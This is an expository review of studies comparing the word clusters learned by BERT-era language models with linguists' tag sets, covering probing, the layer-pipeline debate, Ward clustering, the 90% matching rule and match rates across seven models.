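# How the Word Categories Learned by Language Models Differ from Part-of-Speech and Semantic Tags

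## Linguistic categories, word representations and probes

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them. To do this it converts each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar lists form groups. Some of these groups match categories that linguists use, such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs, but many do not. For example, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports two neighbouring groups of decimal numbers in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One group holds percentages, like the 9.6 in "9.6%", and the other holds sums of money, like the 2.4 in "2.4 million dollars". The standard list of English parts of speech has a single label for both, CD (cardinal number).

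### The tag sets

Linguists have labelled the words of large text collections by hand for decades, choosing each label from a fixed list called a tag set. A part-of-speech (POS) tag gives a word's grammatical class, and a semantic tag gives the kind of meaning the word contributes. Other sets record a word's place in a phrase or the topic it belongs to. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compares language models with all the sets below except Universal Dependencies, and the counts for those sets come from that paper.

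| Tag set | Number of labels | Example | Does the label depend on the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank parts of speech | 36 for words, 12 for punctuation and currency signs | VBD, past-tense verb: *wrote* | Yes |
| Universal Dependencies parts of speech | 17 | VERB: *write*, *writes*, *wrote* | Yes |
| Semantic tags | 73, in 13 groups | GPO, geopolitical origin: *Parisian* | Yes |
| Phrase chunks | 22, for 11 phrase types | B-NP, first word of a noun phrase | Yes |
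| CCG supertags | 1,272 | PP/NP: *in*, before *the US* | Yes |
| WordNet classes | 26 for nouns, with further classes for verbs, adjectives and adverbs | noun.food | No |
| LIWC word lists | Varies by edition | Words about causes | No |

The first two rows both classify words by part of speech, but at different levels of detail. The Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, has six tags for the forms of a verb. Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across languages, has one tag for main verbs and one for auxiliaries. Although its list of tags is shorter overall, it separates prepositions from subordinating conjunctions, which share the Penn tag IN.

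Chunk labels divide a sentence into short phrases and record whether each word begins or continues a phrase, so 11 phrase types produce 22 labels. In Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), each word has a label that specifies how it combines with its neighbours. For example, PP/NP marks a word that takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase with it. There are over a thousand CCG labels because they differ in so many details.

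WordNet is a lexical database that sorts English words into broad classes of meaning. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a set of word lists that psychologists use to study how vocabulary varies with age, personality or health. In the comparisons with language models, researchers look each word up in these two resources, so it gets the same labels wherever it occurs. In the other sets, a word's label depends on its context. For example, *plan* is a singular noun (NN) in "a detailed plan" and a base-form verb (VB) in "we will plan".

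Penn tags and semantic tags can treat the same words differently, as a short example sentence shows. The sentence and its Penn tags come from *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026). The semantic tags follow the examples in the tag list that Sajjad and colleagues print.

| Word | Penn POS tag | Semantic tag |
|---|---|---|
| We | PRP, personal pronoun | PRO, pronoun |
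| must | MD, modal | NEC, necessity |
| carefully | RB, adverb | IST, intersective attribute |
| observe | VB, base-form verb | EXS, untensed simple event |
| the | DT, determiner | DEF, definite |
| rules | NNS, plural noun | CON, concept |

If *must* is replaced with *could* or *will*, the Penn tag stays the same, but the semantic tag changes to possibility or future tense. The semantic scheme also groups words that the grammatical one separates. The tag IST covers both the adjective *vegetarian* and the adverb *quickly*, and EXS covers both the noun *destruction* and the verb in *to walk*. Neither scheme is therefore a refinement of the other. Neither separates the two kinds of decimals in BERT, because the semantic tag for concrete quantities would cover both percentages and sums of money.

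### Tokens, layers and representations

BERT splits text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word becomes several subword pieces. Linguists tag whole words, so comparing BERT's representations with their tags requires combining the pieces of each word. Dalvi and colleagues did this by averaging the pieces' vectors.

The model first looks up each token in a table that gives it a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. *Toronto* has the same entry in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version of BERT and 24 in the large one. Each layer computes a new vector for each token and mixes in information from the other tokens in the sentence, so from the first layer on, the vector for *Toronto* in a sentence about travel differs from the one in a sentence about baseball. A word's representation at a given layer is the vector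 the model computes for it in context at that layer. In BERT's base version, each representation has 768 numbers, and each occurrence of a word has 12 representations plus the context-free table entry, which researchers often call layer 0.

The training task shapes these vectors. BERT's developers hid some of the words in 3.3 billion words of English text and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another. Models of the GPT type learn instead to predict the next word, and each of their representations draws only on the text up to that point. The developers do not supply parts of speech or any other tags in either case. If nouns end up near other nouns, that arrangement results from learning to predict words.

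Much of what researchers know about grammar inside language models still comes from BERT, though it is small and old by the standards of 2026. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of such models. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%.

### How a probe works

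People can't tell a word's part of speech by looking at the 768 numbers that represent it, so researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's representations. Probing for parts of speech has three steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that its internal numbers no longer change. Run sentences with hand-made POS tags through it and store the representation of every word at the layer of interest.
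2. Train the classifier to predict each word's tag from the stored vector alone.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training.

Freezing the model prevents it from changing its representations to fit the test. If accuracy is high, the tag is recoverable from that layer, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the layer's vectors. High accuracy does not show how the representations are organised or whether the model uses this information when it predicts words.

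A probe's score also needs a baseline. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that a probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, before any context had entered the vectors. Most words have one usual tag, so the probe can often predict the tag from the word alone. Only the improvement over 89% can be credited to the layers above.

Graichen and colleagues coded the results of 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information. They warn, however, that failures may be less likely to be published.

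### The pipeline claim of 2019 and its later fate

Older language-processing systems often worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, and the next worked out the sentence's structure. Later ones picked out names of people and places, determined who did what to whom (semantic roles), and linked pronouns to what they refer to (coreference). Tenney and colleagues asked whether the layers of BERT follow the same order.

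They used eight labelling tasks, most of them taken from these stages. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first saw only layer 0, the next saw layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

and the average layer at which the gains arrive, which they call the expected layer, is

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1 upwards.

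Suppose a score rises by 6 points with layer 1, by 3 with layer 2 and by 1 with layer 3, and then stays flat. The expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.5. A second measure was the weight a probe learned to put on each layer when it could draw on all of them at once.

Part-of-speech information appeared earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This order held only on average. In the fragment "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. At higher layers, after identifying it as the thing that was smoked, the probes relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and warns that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it. Jawahar and colleagues found a similar order in the same year, with surface features in BERT's lower layers,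 syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the upper layers. Many researchers adopted this account.

The first serious objection concerned the test sentences. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the 2019 results but disputed their interpretation. Some tasks require decisions about distant words and others about adjacent ones, and longer distances raise the expected layer for any task. In their clearest example, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of distances, but a higher one if the test set contained only long-distance dependencies and short names. By varying the mix of distances, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks, which did not include part-of-speech tagging. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so the layers do impose some constraint,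 but a ranking that depends this much on the choice of examples is weak evidence for a fixed sequence of stages.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, ran statistical tests on the published results. For the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed stage in the pipeline was 0.596 (1 would be perfect agreement). Without the surface tasks it fell to 0.269, so syntax and semantics were barely distinguishable by layer. In the data of Tenney and colleagues, expected layers correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but layer weights correlated only weakly (0.319). The largest gain for each of the eight tasks came within the first four of 24 layers. Niu and colleagues judged the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". They argued that the same data would fit a model in which surface,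 syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers.

Later work supports a looser version of this idea. Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies most often locate syntax in the middle layers, where it is stronger, though it also appears in other layers. They favour gradual, overlapping stages over a strict pipeline. Acevedo and colleagues describe a syntax-then-semantics order as the emerging consensus for large models, but in their own measurements on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, meaning seems to build up with depth while syntax remains present throughout. They compared sentences that share a sequence of POS tags, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", using a similarity score that runs from 0 for unrelated sets of representations to 1. When they concatenated the vectors of each sentence's last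 six tokens, the score for these sentences stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases, which share meaning but not wording, were dissimilar in the early layers and similar in the central ones.

Some of the newest support does not use probes. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, studied the lengths and directions of vectors in five models, including BERT. In early layers, the more closely a token's vector aligns with that of a function word such as *the* or *and*, the shorter that token's vector tends to be. Deleting the function words that show this pattern most strongly from BERT's early layers cut part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10% but left performance on semantic tasks largely intact. The result is more interesting because Penn also co-authored the sceptical 2022 paper. However, it concerns the division between function words and content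 words, which is far coarser than any tag set in the table above.

The researchers in this dispute chose the categories before they examined the models. This is reasonable for locating a known category, but it can hide an unknown one. A probe for the tag CD only needs to distinguish numbers from other words, so it would score just as well if BERT grouped all decimals together instead of separating percentages from money as it actually does. Dalvi and colleagues made this criticism of probing in general, and it raises the question of which categories a model forms when researchers don't supply a list.

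## How learned clusters are found and matched to tags

Dalvi and colleagues looked for BERT's categories without supplying a list of categories in advance. They grouped the model's representations by distance alone and consulted tags only afterwards. Sajjad and colleagues, the same six researchers, turned the procedure into a framework called ConceptX and applied it to seven models. Both studies follow the same steps.

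1. Draw 250,000 sentences, about 5 million words, at random from a collection of news text from 2018.
2. Filter the words until between 200,000 and 250,000 occurrences remain.
3. Run the sentences through the model and store one vector for each remaining occurrence at each layer, averaging the vectors of subword pieces.
4. Sort the vectors of each layer into 1,000 clusters. Every layer gets its own clustering.
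5. Tag the words automatically.
6. Test each cluster against each tag.

### Ward's method

Both papers cluster with Ward's method, which the statistician Joe Ward described in 1963. It starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until the chosen number, K, remains. At each step it merges the pair with the lowest cost:

cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖a − b‖²

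Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of vectors in the two clusters, and a and b are the clusters' centroids, the averages of their vectors. The last factor is the squared distance between the centroids. The cost is how much a merger increases the error sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared distances from each vector to its cluster's centroid (Murtagh and Legendre, 2011, *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*).

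An example with single numbers instead of vectors illustrates the formula. Let A contain 1 and 3, with centroid 2, and let B contain only 8. The sum of squares is 1 + 1 = 2 for A and 0 for B. Merging them gives a centroid of 4 and a sum of squares of 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, an increase of 24. The formula also gives (2 × 1)/3 × 6² = 24.

Ward's method merges small clusters readily but tends to keep large ones apart. Merging two single vectors at distance d increases the within-cluster sum of squares by d²/2, while merging two clusters of 100 vectors each, with centroids the same distance apart, increases it by 50d². A broad category like "noun" is therefore unlikely to end up in one cluster if its members form several groups with even moderate gaps between them. This means some of the fine detail in learned clusters comes from the algorithm as well as from the model.

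The result is also only an approximation. Finding the grouping with the smallest possible sum of squares takes too much computation for large samples, so Ward's method makes the merger that increases the sum least at each step and never undoes it. *Analysis of Ward's Method* (2019) notes that the best merger at one step can make later clusterings worse. The choice of software can also change the result. Murtagh and Legendre found that two standard functions for Ward clustering in the statistics program R give different outputs from the same table of distances, because one of them requires the user to square the distances first.

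### Memory limits and the choice of words

Ward's method stores the distance between every pair of vectors, so its memory use grows with the square of the sample size. A sample of 200,000 vectors has about 20 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory needed at about 400 gigabytes. Clustering all 5 million words in the sampled sentences would take 625 times as much, or 250 terabytes. Some other merging rules need less memory, but they rely on their own assumptions about how the vectors are distributed in space and how noisy they are. Sajjad and colleagues also decided against compressing the vectors, since this might discard information, and reduced the number of words instead.

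The two studies selected words in nearly opposite ways. Dalvi and colleagues removed words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words (grammatical words such as determiners, prepositions and pronouns). This left about 210,000 occurrences of fairly rare words. Sajjad and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times and capped the rest at ten occurrences each, which left 25,000 different words in ten contexts each.

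These filters limit what the comparison can find. In the BERT study, no cluster could match the tag for determiners (DT) or personal pronouns (PRP) because the sample contained no such words, so the missing matches are not evidence about BERT. A sample of rare words also contains many names, which makes clusters of names more likely.

Sajjad and colleagues checked whether their choice of vocabulary affected the results by repeating the analysis on words that occurred two to ten times. The patterns across layers were largely the same, with slight differences for WordNet and LIWC that they attributed to the many proper nouns in the second sample. This supports their account of which layers match which tags best, but the number of matches could still depend on the frequency filter.

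There is evidence that filtering words by frequency reduces the match between clusters and part-of-speech tags. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) removed all words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times from their data for Llama-2-7B. At layer 20, the share of clusters that matched a part-of-speech tag fell from 27.5% to 22.2%, and the share of tags with at least one matching cluster fell much further, from 55.6% to 28.9%. The filter also halved the amount of data, so the test does not isolate the effect of losing particular words. Still, closed-class words are among the most frequent in English, so removing them would probably leave some tags without a cluster.

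### The 90% rule

A cluster C matches a tag t if

(occurrences in C with tag t) / (all occurrences in C) ≥ 0.9

Suppose that a cluster contains ten verbs about thinking, each occurring once.

| Form | Words | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense (VBD) | *thought, guessed, knew, believed* | 40% |
| Gerund (VBG) | *thinking, guessing, knowing* | 30% |
| Base form (VB) | *think, guess, know* | 30% |

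No Penn tag comes close to covering 90% of the cluster, so it has no match. If the researcher merges the Penn verb tags into a single "verb" tag, that tag covers 100% of the same cluster and matches it, though the model has not changed. The lack of a match only means that no single tag in the set covers 90% of the cluster, which can still be orderly.

The formula that Sajjad and colleagues print instead divides the number of shared words by J, which they define as the number of words in the human category. If a sample had 2,500 adjectives, a cluster would need 2,250 of them to match the tag "adjective" under this formula, and a cluster containing only *good* and *great* would score 2/2,500. But in an appendix, they count this two-word cluster as a match because over 90% of its words are adjectives. The version in the conference proceedings has the same denominator.

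The J looks like a slip of notation, since dividing by the size of the cluster is the only reading that fits the rest of the paper. Dalvi and colleagues also state this rule in words. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, a later paper by Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), defines J as the number of words in the first of the two groups it compares. Hawasly and colleagues explicitly divide by the size of the cluster.

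The printed formula has a second problem, because it compares lists of unique words. If the tagger labeled *plan* as a noun in one part of the sample and a verb in another, the formula, taken literally, would count it as both in every cluster where it appears. Dalvi and colleagues instead count each occurrence with the tag it received in its own sentence.

### Why small clusters match too easily

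Sajjad and colleagues gave the *good* and *great* example as a warning that very small clusters often match some tag, which inflates the score. For a cluster of two occurrences drawn at random, the probability that both have a given tag is p², where p is that tag's share of the sample. The probability that they share any tag is the sum of these values over all tags, Σp².

In an invented sample with 30% singular nouns, 20% proper nouns, 15% adjectives, 10% plural nouns and 5% for each of five verb forms, the probability that two random words share a tag is Σp² = 0.175, so more than one in six random pairs would count as a match. Merging the tags into noun, adjective and verb raises this probability to 0.445. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. In clusters of fewer than ten words, the 90% rule requires all the tags to agree, and at ten words it allows one exception.

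| Random words in the cluster | Chance of a match, nine fine tags | Chance of a match, three coarse tags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.6% |

Chance matches become rarer as clusters grow, but this decline is much slower with coarse tags, so some of the improvement from merging tags is due to chance. The problem is limited mainly to the smallest clusters in the published results, because dividing 210,000 to 250,000 occurrences into 1,000 clusters gives an average of more than 200 occurrences per cluster.

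Repetition creates a related problem, since ConceptX keeps up to ten occurrences of each word. If all ten occurrences of *great* formed a cluster, it would match "adjective" without showing that the model groups adjectives together. Durrani and colleagues addressed both problems by considering only clusters with more than five different words and raising the threshold to 95%, and Hawasly and colleagues did the same. However, the Penn tag TO covers only the word *to*, so it can hardly match any cluster under this stricter rule.

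### Purity and completeness

The 90% rule measures purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to one tag. It does not measure completeness, the share of a tag's words that the cluster contains:

purity = (occurrences in C with tag t) / (all occurrences in C)

completeness = (occurrences in C with tag t) / (all occurrences with tag t)

Suppose a sample contains 3,000 past-tense verbs. A model that puts them all in one cluster, with nothing else, gets one match. A model that splits them into 30 pure clusters of 100 gets 30 matches, though each cluster holds only 3.3% of the verbs. The second model scores higher, even though the first model's cluster corresponds much better to the tag. A third model could put 1,000 of the verbs in ten pure clusters, mix the other 2,000 with nouns, and still get ten matches. ConceptX's printed formula, which divides by the size of the human category, would have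 measured completeness, the share of a tag's words that a cluster contains.

With 1,000 clusters and only 48 Penn tags, common tags have to be split among clusters, so we can't expect a single cluster to have high completeness. But the rule doesn't measure how the tags are split. BERT's clusters of percentages and sums of money both match the tag CD, so the rule counts two agreements with the tag set, and the distinction between percentages and money doesn't affect the score.

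Hawasly and colleagues added a second measure, coverage, the share of tags with at least one matching cluster. Their overall score is the average of coverage and the share of clusters with a match. Coverage identifies tags with no matching cluster, but it doesn't measure completeness either, because a single pure cluster of past-tense verbs is enough to cover VBD, no matter which clusters contain the rest.

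### Choosing the number of clusters

The score depends on K, the number of clusters. If K equalled the number of vectors, each cluster would contain one occurrence and match that occurrence's tag, so the score would be 100%. A percentage of matching clusters therefore means little without the value of K.

Two standard methods for choosing K, the number of clusters, failed. The elbow method plots the error within clusters against K and looks for a bend after which adding clusters reduces the error much less. Sajjad and colleagues found no bend, because the error kept falling until many clusters had fewer than five words. The silhouette method compares each vector's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. Its best score was at K = 10, which is fewer groups than even the 17 part-of-speech tags of Universal Dependencies.

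One possible explanation is that the vectors have no single natural number of groups. In BERT, for example, percentages and sums of money are next to each other in the tree of mergers, so they form one group of decimals at one level and two groups at the level below, and neither level is more correct.

Sajjad and colleagues tried values of K from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise. Dalvi and colleagues chose the same number to avoid having many clusters with over 1,000 occurrences or many with fewer than five different words. The trends across layers were largely unchanged at K = 600, and Durrani and colleagues found consistent patterns at 600 and 1,000. As with the second sample, this is good evidence for the trends but not for any particular percentage. Later studies have used other settings. For example, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting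 Language Models* (2025) uses Ward clustering as a baseline with 400 clusters and up to 20 occurrences per word, so its clusters are not directly comparable with those of ConceptX.

### Errors of the automatic taggers

The news sentences had not been tagged by hand, so Sajjad and colleagues trained BERT-based taggers on hand-annotated text and used them to label the sample. On test sentences, the taggers' accuracy was 96.7% for part-of-speech tags, 96.2% for semantic tags, 96.9% for chunk labels and 94.9% for CCG supertags.

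These tagging errors count against the 10% allowance. If they were evenly spread, a cluster made up entirely of past-tense verbs would appear 96.7% pure and still match, but one that was really 92% past-tense verbs would appear about 89% pure and fail. Durrani and colleagues used a 95% threshold, at which a CCG tagger with 94.9% accuracy would, on average, make even a pure cluster fall just short. Hawasly and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of algorithms by using hand-tagged text.

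Tagging mistakes are unlikely to be evenly spread, however, and they could also create false matches. The taggers are versions of BERT with additional training. The example tagger on the project's code page, *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, is a multilingual BERT trained for part-of-speech tagging. If BERT represents an unusual noun much like an adjective, the clustering may put it among adjectives and the tagger may label it an adjective. The cluster and tag would then match because of a shared error, and the accuracy figures do not measure how often this happens.

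### Cheaper clustering algorithms

Hawasly and colleagues looked for algorithms that could handle more data. One was k-means, which starts with K centroids, assigns every vector to the nearest one, recalculates the centroids and repeats until they stop changing. It compares vectors with K centroids instead of with one another, so its memory use grows in proportion to the sample size rather than its square. The other was the leaders algorithm, which passes through the data once and groups each vector with an earlier one if they lie within a set distance. It replaces each group with its centroid, and Ward's method then clusters the centroids. The resulting clusters depend on the order of the data and the chosen distance.

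The researchers needed a known target to compare the algorithms, so they trained BERT further on part-of-speech tagging, which reorganises its upper layers around the tags. They then measured how well each algorithm recovered the tags from the last layer, using 600 clusters and the 95% threshold. The table shows memory and processor time averaged over the last three layers.

| Algorithm | Word occurrences | Clusters that match a tag | Tags with a matching cluster | Memory | Processor time |
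|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| k-means, same data | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not given | not given |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| k-means, all data | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB | 9.0 hours |

On the same data, k-means produced more clusters that matched tags than Ward's method did, and with nearly four times as much data it also covered more tags. K-means also did better with semantic tags and CCG supertags, though the leaders method had the highest share of matching CCG clusters in the tenth and eleventh layers. These savings made it practical to cluster phrases and the representations of Llama-2.

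This test favours algorithms that recover groups resembling tags, because the additional training had created such groups. It does not show which algorithm is best at finding mixed clusters in an ordinary model. K-means may be poorly suited to that task. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes that k-means assumes roughly spherical clusters of similar size, but Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's clusters were irregular in shape. They also got inaccurate results when they tried to assign new words to the cluster with the nearest centroid, which is how k-means assigns words.

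Clusters of similar size are a poor fit for language, because a few words are very common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compared, in three languages, how well algorithms find a vocabulary without labels. Methods that build clusters from the bottom up consistently recovered word types better than k-means and other centroid-based methods. ConceptX's limit of ten occurrences per word reduces the imbalance in word frequency, but the imbalance returns when a whole text is clustered.

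The objection also partly applies to Ward's method. It builds clusters from the bottom up, but it chooses which clusters to merge based on the distances between their centroids, and it aims to minimise the same sum of squares as k-means. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that a group has the shape they both favour. The 2026 study got good results with graph clustering, which links similar items without relying on centroids, but found that this method also scales poorly to large datasets.

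## How many learned clusters match the tag sets

In BERT's last layer, 297 of 1,000 learned clusters match a Penn part-of-speech tag. Dalvi and colleagues found fewer matches for every other set they tried, so even the best set leaves about 70% of the clusters unlabeled. Besides linguists' tags, they checked properties that a program can read directly from the text, such as capital letters, shared letter sequences and position in the sentence.

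| Property shared by at least 90% of the cluster | Clusters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Penn part-of-speech tag | 297 |
| Casing (title case or upper case) | 229 |
| Semantic tag | 96 |
| CCG supertag | 87 |
| Phrase chunk label | 63 |
| WordNet class | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Letter sequence (n-gram) | 20 |
| LIWC word list | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

The rows can't be added up because one cluster can count in several of them. A cluster of German surnames, for example, could match the Penn tag for proper nouns, the semantic tag for persons and title case. Something other than capital letters may group the words in such a cluster. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that matched casing in their own data consisted of named entities.

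Some tag sets are also harder to match than others. CCG has 1,272 labels, so a cluster has to be very uniform to match one of them. Chunking has only 22 labels, but clusters match them even less often, probably because a chunk label depends heavily on a word's neighbours. In "the rules", *rules* continues a noun phrase, while in "rules matter" it begins one, and there is little reason for a model's representations of the two uses to be far apart.

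When Dalvi and colleagues merged the Penn tags into nine coarse ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

### Averages for seven models

Sajjad and colleagues made the same comparison for every layer of seven models from BERT's generation. Two are versions of BERT, one trained on text with capital letters (cased) and one on lowercased text (uncased). Multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R learned from text in many languages. RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet are English models that differ from BERT in training or design. The table gives averages over layers, as percentages of all clusters.

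| Model | POS, fine | POS, coarse | Semantic, fine | Semantic, coarse | Any set, fine | Any set, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 13 | 42 | 7 | 15 | 47.2 | 61.5 |
| BERT, uncased | 16 | 43 | 9 | 18 | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| mBERT | 26 | 53 | 16 | 26 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| XLM-R | 24 | 47 | 11 | 21 | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 43 | 10 | 20 | 50.1 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 42 | 9 | 17 | 51.6 | 64.0 |
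| XLNet | 17 | 39 | 10 | 18 | 43.6 | 55.3 |

The coarse columns use 27 part-of-speech tags and 15 semantic tags. The coarse part-of-speech set combines the four noun tags into one and the six verb tags into another, but it still has 27 tags because punctuation marks and small classes such as modals kept their own.

The "any set" columns need some care. They count a cluster as explained if it matches anything on the whole list, and the list includes suffixes, capital letters and arbitrary letter sequences. One BERT cluster, for instance, matches because its words contain the letters *ace*. Sajjad and colleagues summarise their result by saying that roughly half of the clusters adhere to linguistic concepts, but some of that half only share a spelling. (Their text also reports that coarse labels raise the overall match by up to 17 points, in uncased BERT. Their tables give 13 points for that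 model and a maximum of 14, for cased BERT.)

XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, even though fewer of its clusters match the tags, so a higher match rate is not a sign of a better model either.

### Why BERT scores 30% in one study and 13% in the other

Both figures are for the cased version of BERT and the same Penn tags, and both studies used 1,000 clusters per layer. But the 30% is for the last layer alone, while the 13% is an average that includes early layers, where few clusters match parts of speech. Dalvi and colleagues also favoured rarer words than Sajjad and colleagues did when choosing what to cluster.

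Uncased BERT gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of layer matters. In mBERT's best layer, 38.9% of clusters match a part-of-speech tag, which Sajjad and colleagues say is 18% higher than in uncased BERT. If they mean percentage points, the figure for uncased BERT is about 21% in its best layer, compared with an average of 16%. A similar difference in cased BERT would explain only about 5 points of the 17-point gap between the two studies, and the choice of words would have to explain most of the rest.

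The many names among the rare words are a likely explanation for the gap between the studies. A cluster of names easily reaches 90% for the tag NNP (singular proper noun), whereas a cluster of common nouns often mixes singulars and plurals. This would also explain why the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8 once the noun tags are merged. The casing figures support this explanation too, since 23% of clusters match in the rare-word sample and only 7–11% in the other, though some of that difference comes from the choice of layer. The match rates of 30% and 13% for BERT therefore each apply only to a particular vocabulary and choice of layers.

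### How much of the mismatch is granularity

Many clusters may be unmatched only because BERT groups words more coarsely than the Penn Treebank does. The cluster of verbs about thinking, for example, mixes tenses and matches only after the verb tags are merged.

In BERT's last layer, 703 clusters match no fine part-of-speech tag. About 200 of them (29%) do match a coarse tag when the fine tags are merged. The averages for the seven models are similar, ranging from 27% (XLNet) to 36% (mBERT). For semantic tags, the share is only 9–12%. On these figures, granularity explains about a third of the mismatch with parts of speech and about a tenth with semantic tags.

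Even the third overstates how well the tag set fits the clusters. Both papers conclude from the rise that models learn a coarser version of the linguists' hierarchy, but coarse matches only weakly support that conclusion. Words for food are mostly nouns, so a cluster of singular and plural food words will match "noun" even if the grammatical class played no part in forming it. Merging more tags produces more matches of this kind, and if all the tags were merged into one, every cluster would match.

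After merging, 58% of cased BERT's clusters still match no part of speech on average. Some of these clusters group words with similar spelling regardless of word class, and such clusters are common in early layers. Spelling can't be the main explanation in the last layer, where only 2% of clusters match a letter sequence and half still match no coarse part of speech. When the other tag sets are also counted, with parts of speech and semantic tags in their coarse versions, the unexplained share falls to 38.5% for cased BERT. It ranges from 19% in XLM-R to 45% in XLNet.

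Clustering can detect when a model organises its words around the tags, so the method itself does not force the figures to be this low. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), 83% to 87% of last-layer clusters match a part-of-speech tag in versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R that had received further training on tagging.

### How many parts of speech a cluster combines

Sajjad and colleagues also counted how many fine part-of-speech tags it takes to cover 90% of a cluster, and they give figures for up to six tags. A cluster of past-tense verbs needs one tag, and a cluster that mixes past-tense verbs with gerunds needs two. The last two columns below show each row's total and, for comparison, the overall match with fine labels.

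| Model | One tag | Two | Three | Four to six | Sum | Match with any set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 13% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 47% | 47.2% |
| BERT, uncased | 16% | 12% | 13% | 7% | 48% | 50.4% |
| mBERT | 26% | 20% | 14% | 5% | 65% | 66.0% |
| XLM-R | 24% | 23% | 18% | 5% | 70% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 50% | 50.1% |
| ALBERT | 17% | 13% | 15% | 7% | 52% | 51.6% |
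| XLNet | 17% | 12% | 9% | 4% | 42% | 43.6% |

The figures probably don't cover all clusters. Every cluster can reach 90% with enough tags, so if they did, the 53% missing from cased BERT's total would need seven tags or more. That seems unlikely because the percentages are already falling quickly, with 6% of its clusters needing four tags, 2% needing five and 1% needing six.

The last column suggests another explanation, that the count includes only clusters that had already matched something, perhaps a suffix or a WordNet class. In every model, the sum is within about 2.5 points of the share of clusters that match at least one set. The paper doesn't say that the count was restricted this way, and the agreement could be a coincidence, but that would be surprising across seven models.

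Sajjad and colleagues use the table to explain the unmatched clusters, and conclude that a combination of three categories can explain a majority of clusters. If its figures are read as shares of all clusters, the first three columns add up to more than half only in mBERT and XLM-R, and to 38% in cased BERT. The table shows that many clusters combine two or three parts of speech, but it is poor evidence about the clusters that match nothing.

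### Changes from layer to layer

The matches change clearly with depth, which the averages don't show. Both studies plotted a curve for each tag set and divided it by that set's own maximum, so the curves show where in the network each set matches best but can't be used to compare the number of matches between sets at a given layer.

Clusters with a common letter sequence are most common in the table of context-free vectors before the first layer and become rarer in later layers. Both papers attribute them to the splitting of words into subword pieces, because words that share a piece begin with partly identical vectors. In BERT, however, suffix matches peak in the lower-middle layers. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that a suffix such as *-ful* does so because it carries grammatical information, unlike a random string like *ome*. In RoBERTa and XLNet, suffix matches decline steadily from the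 start.

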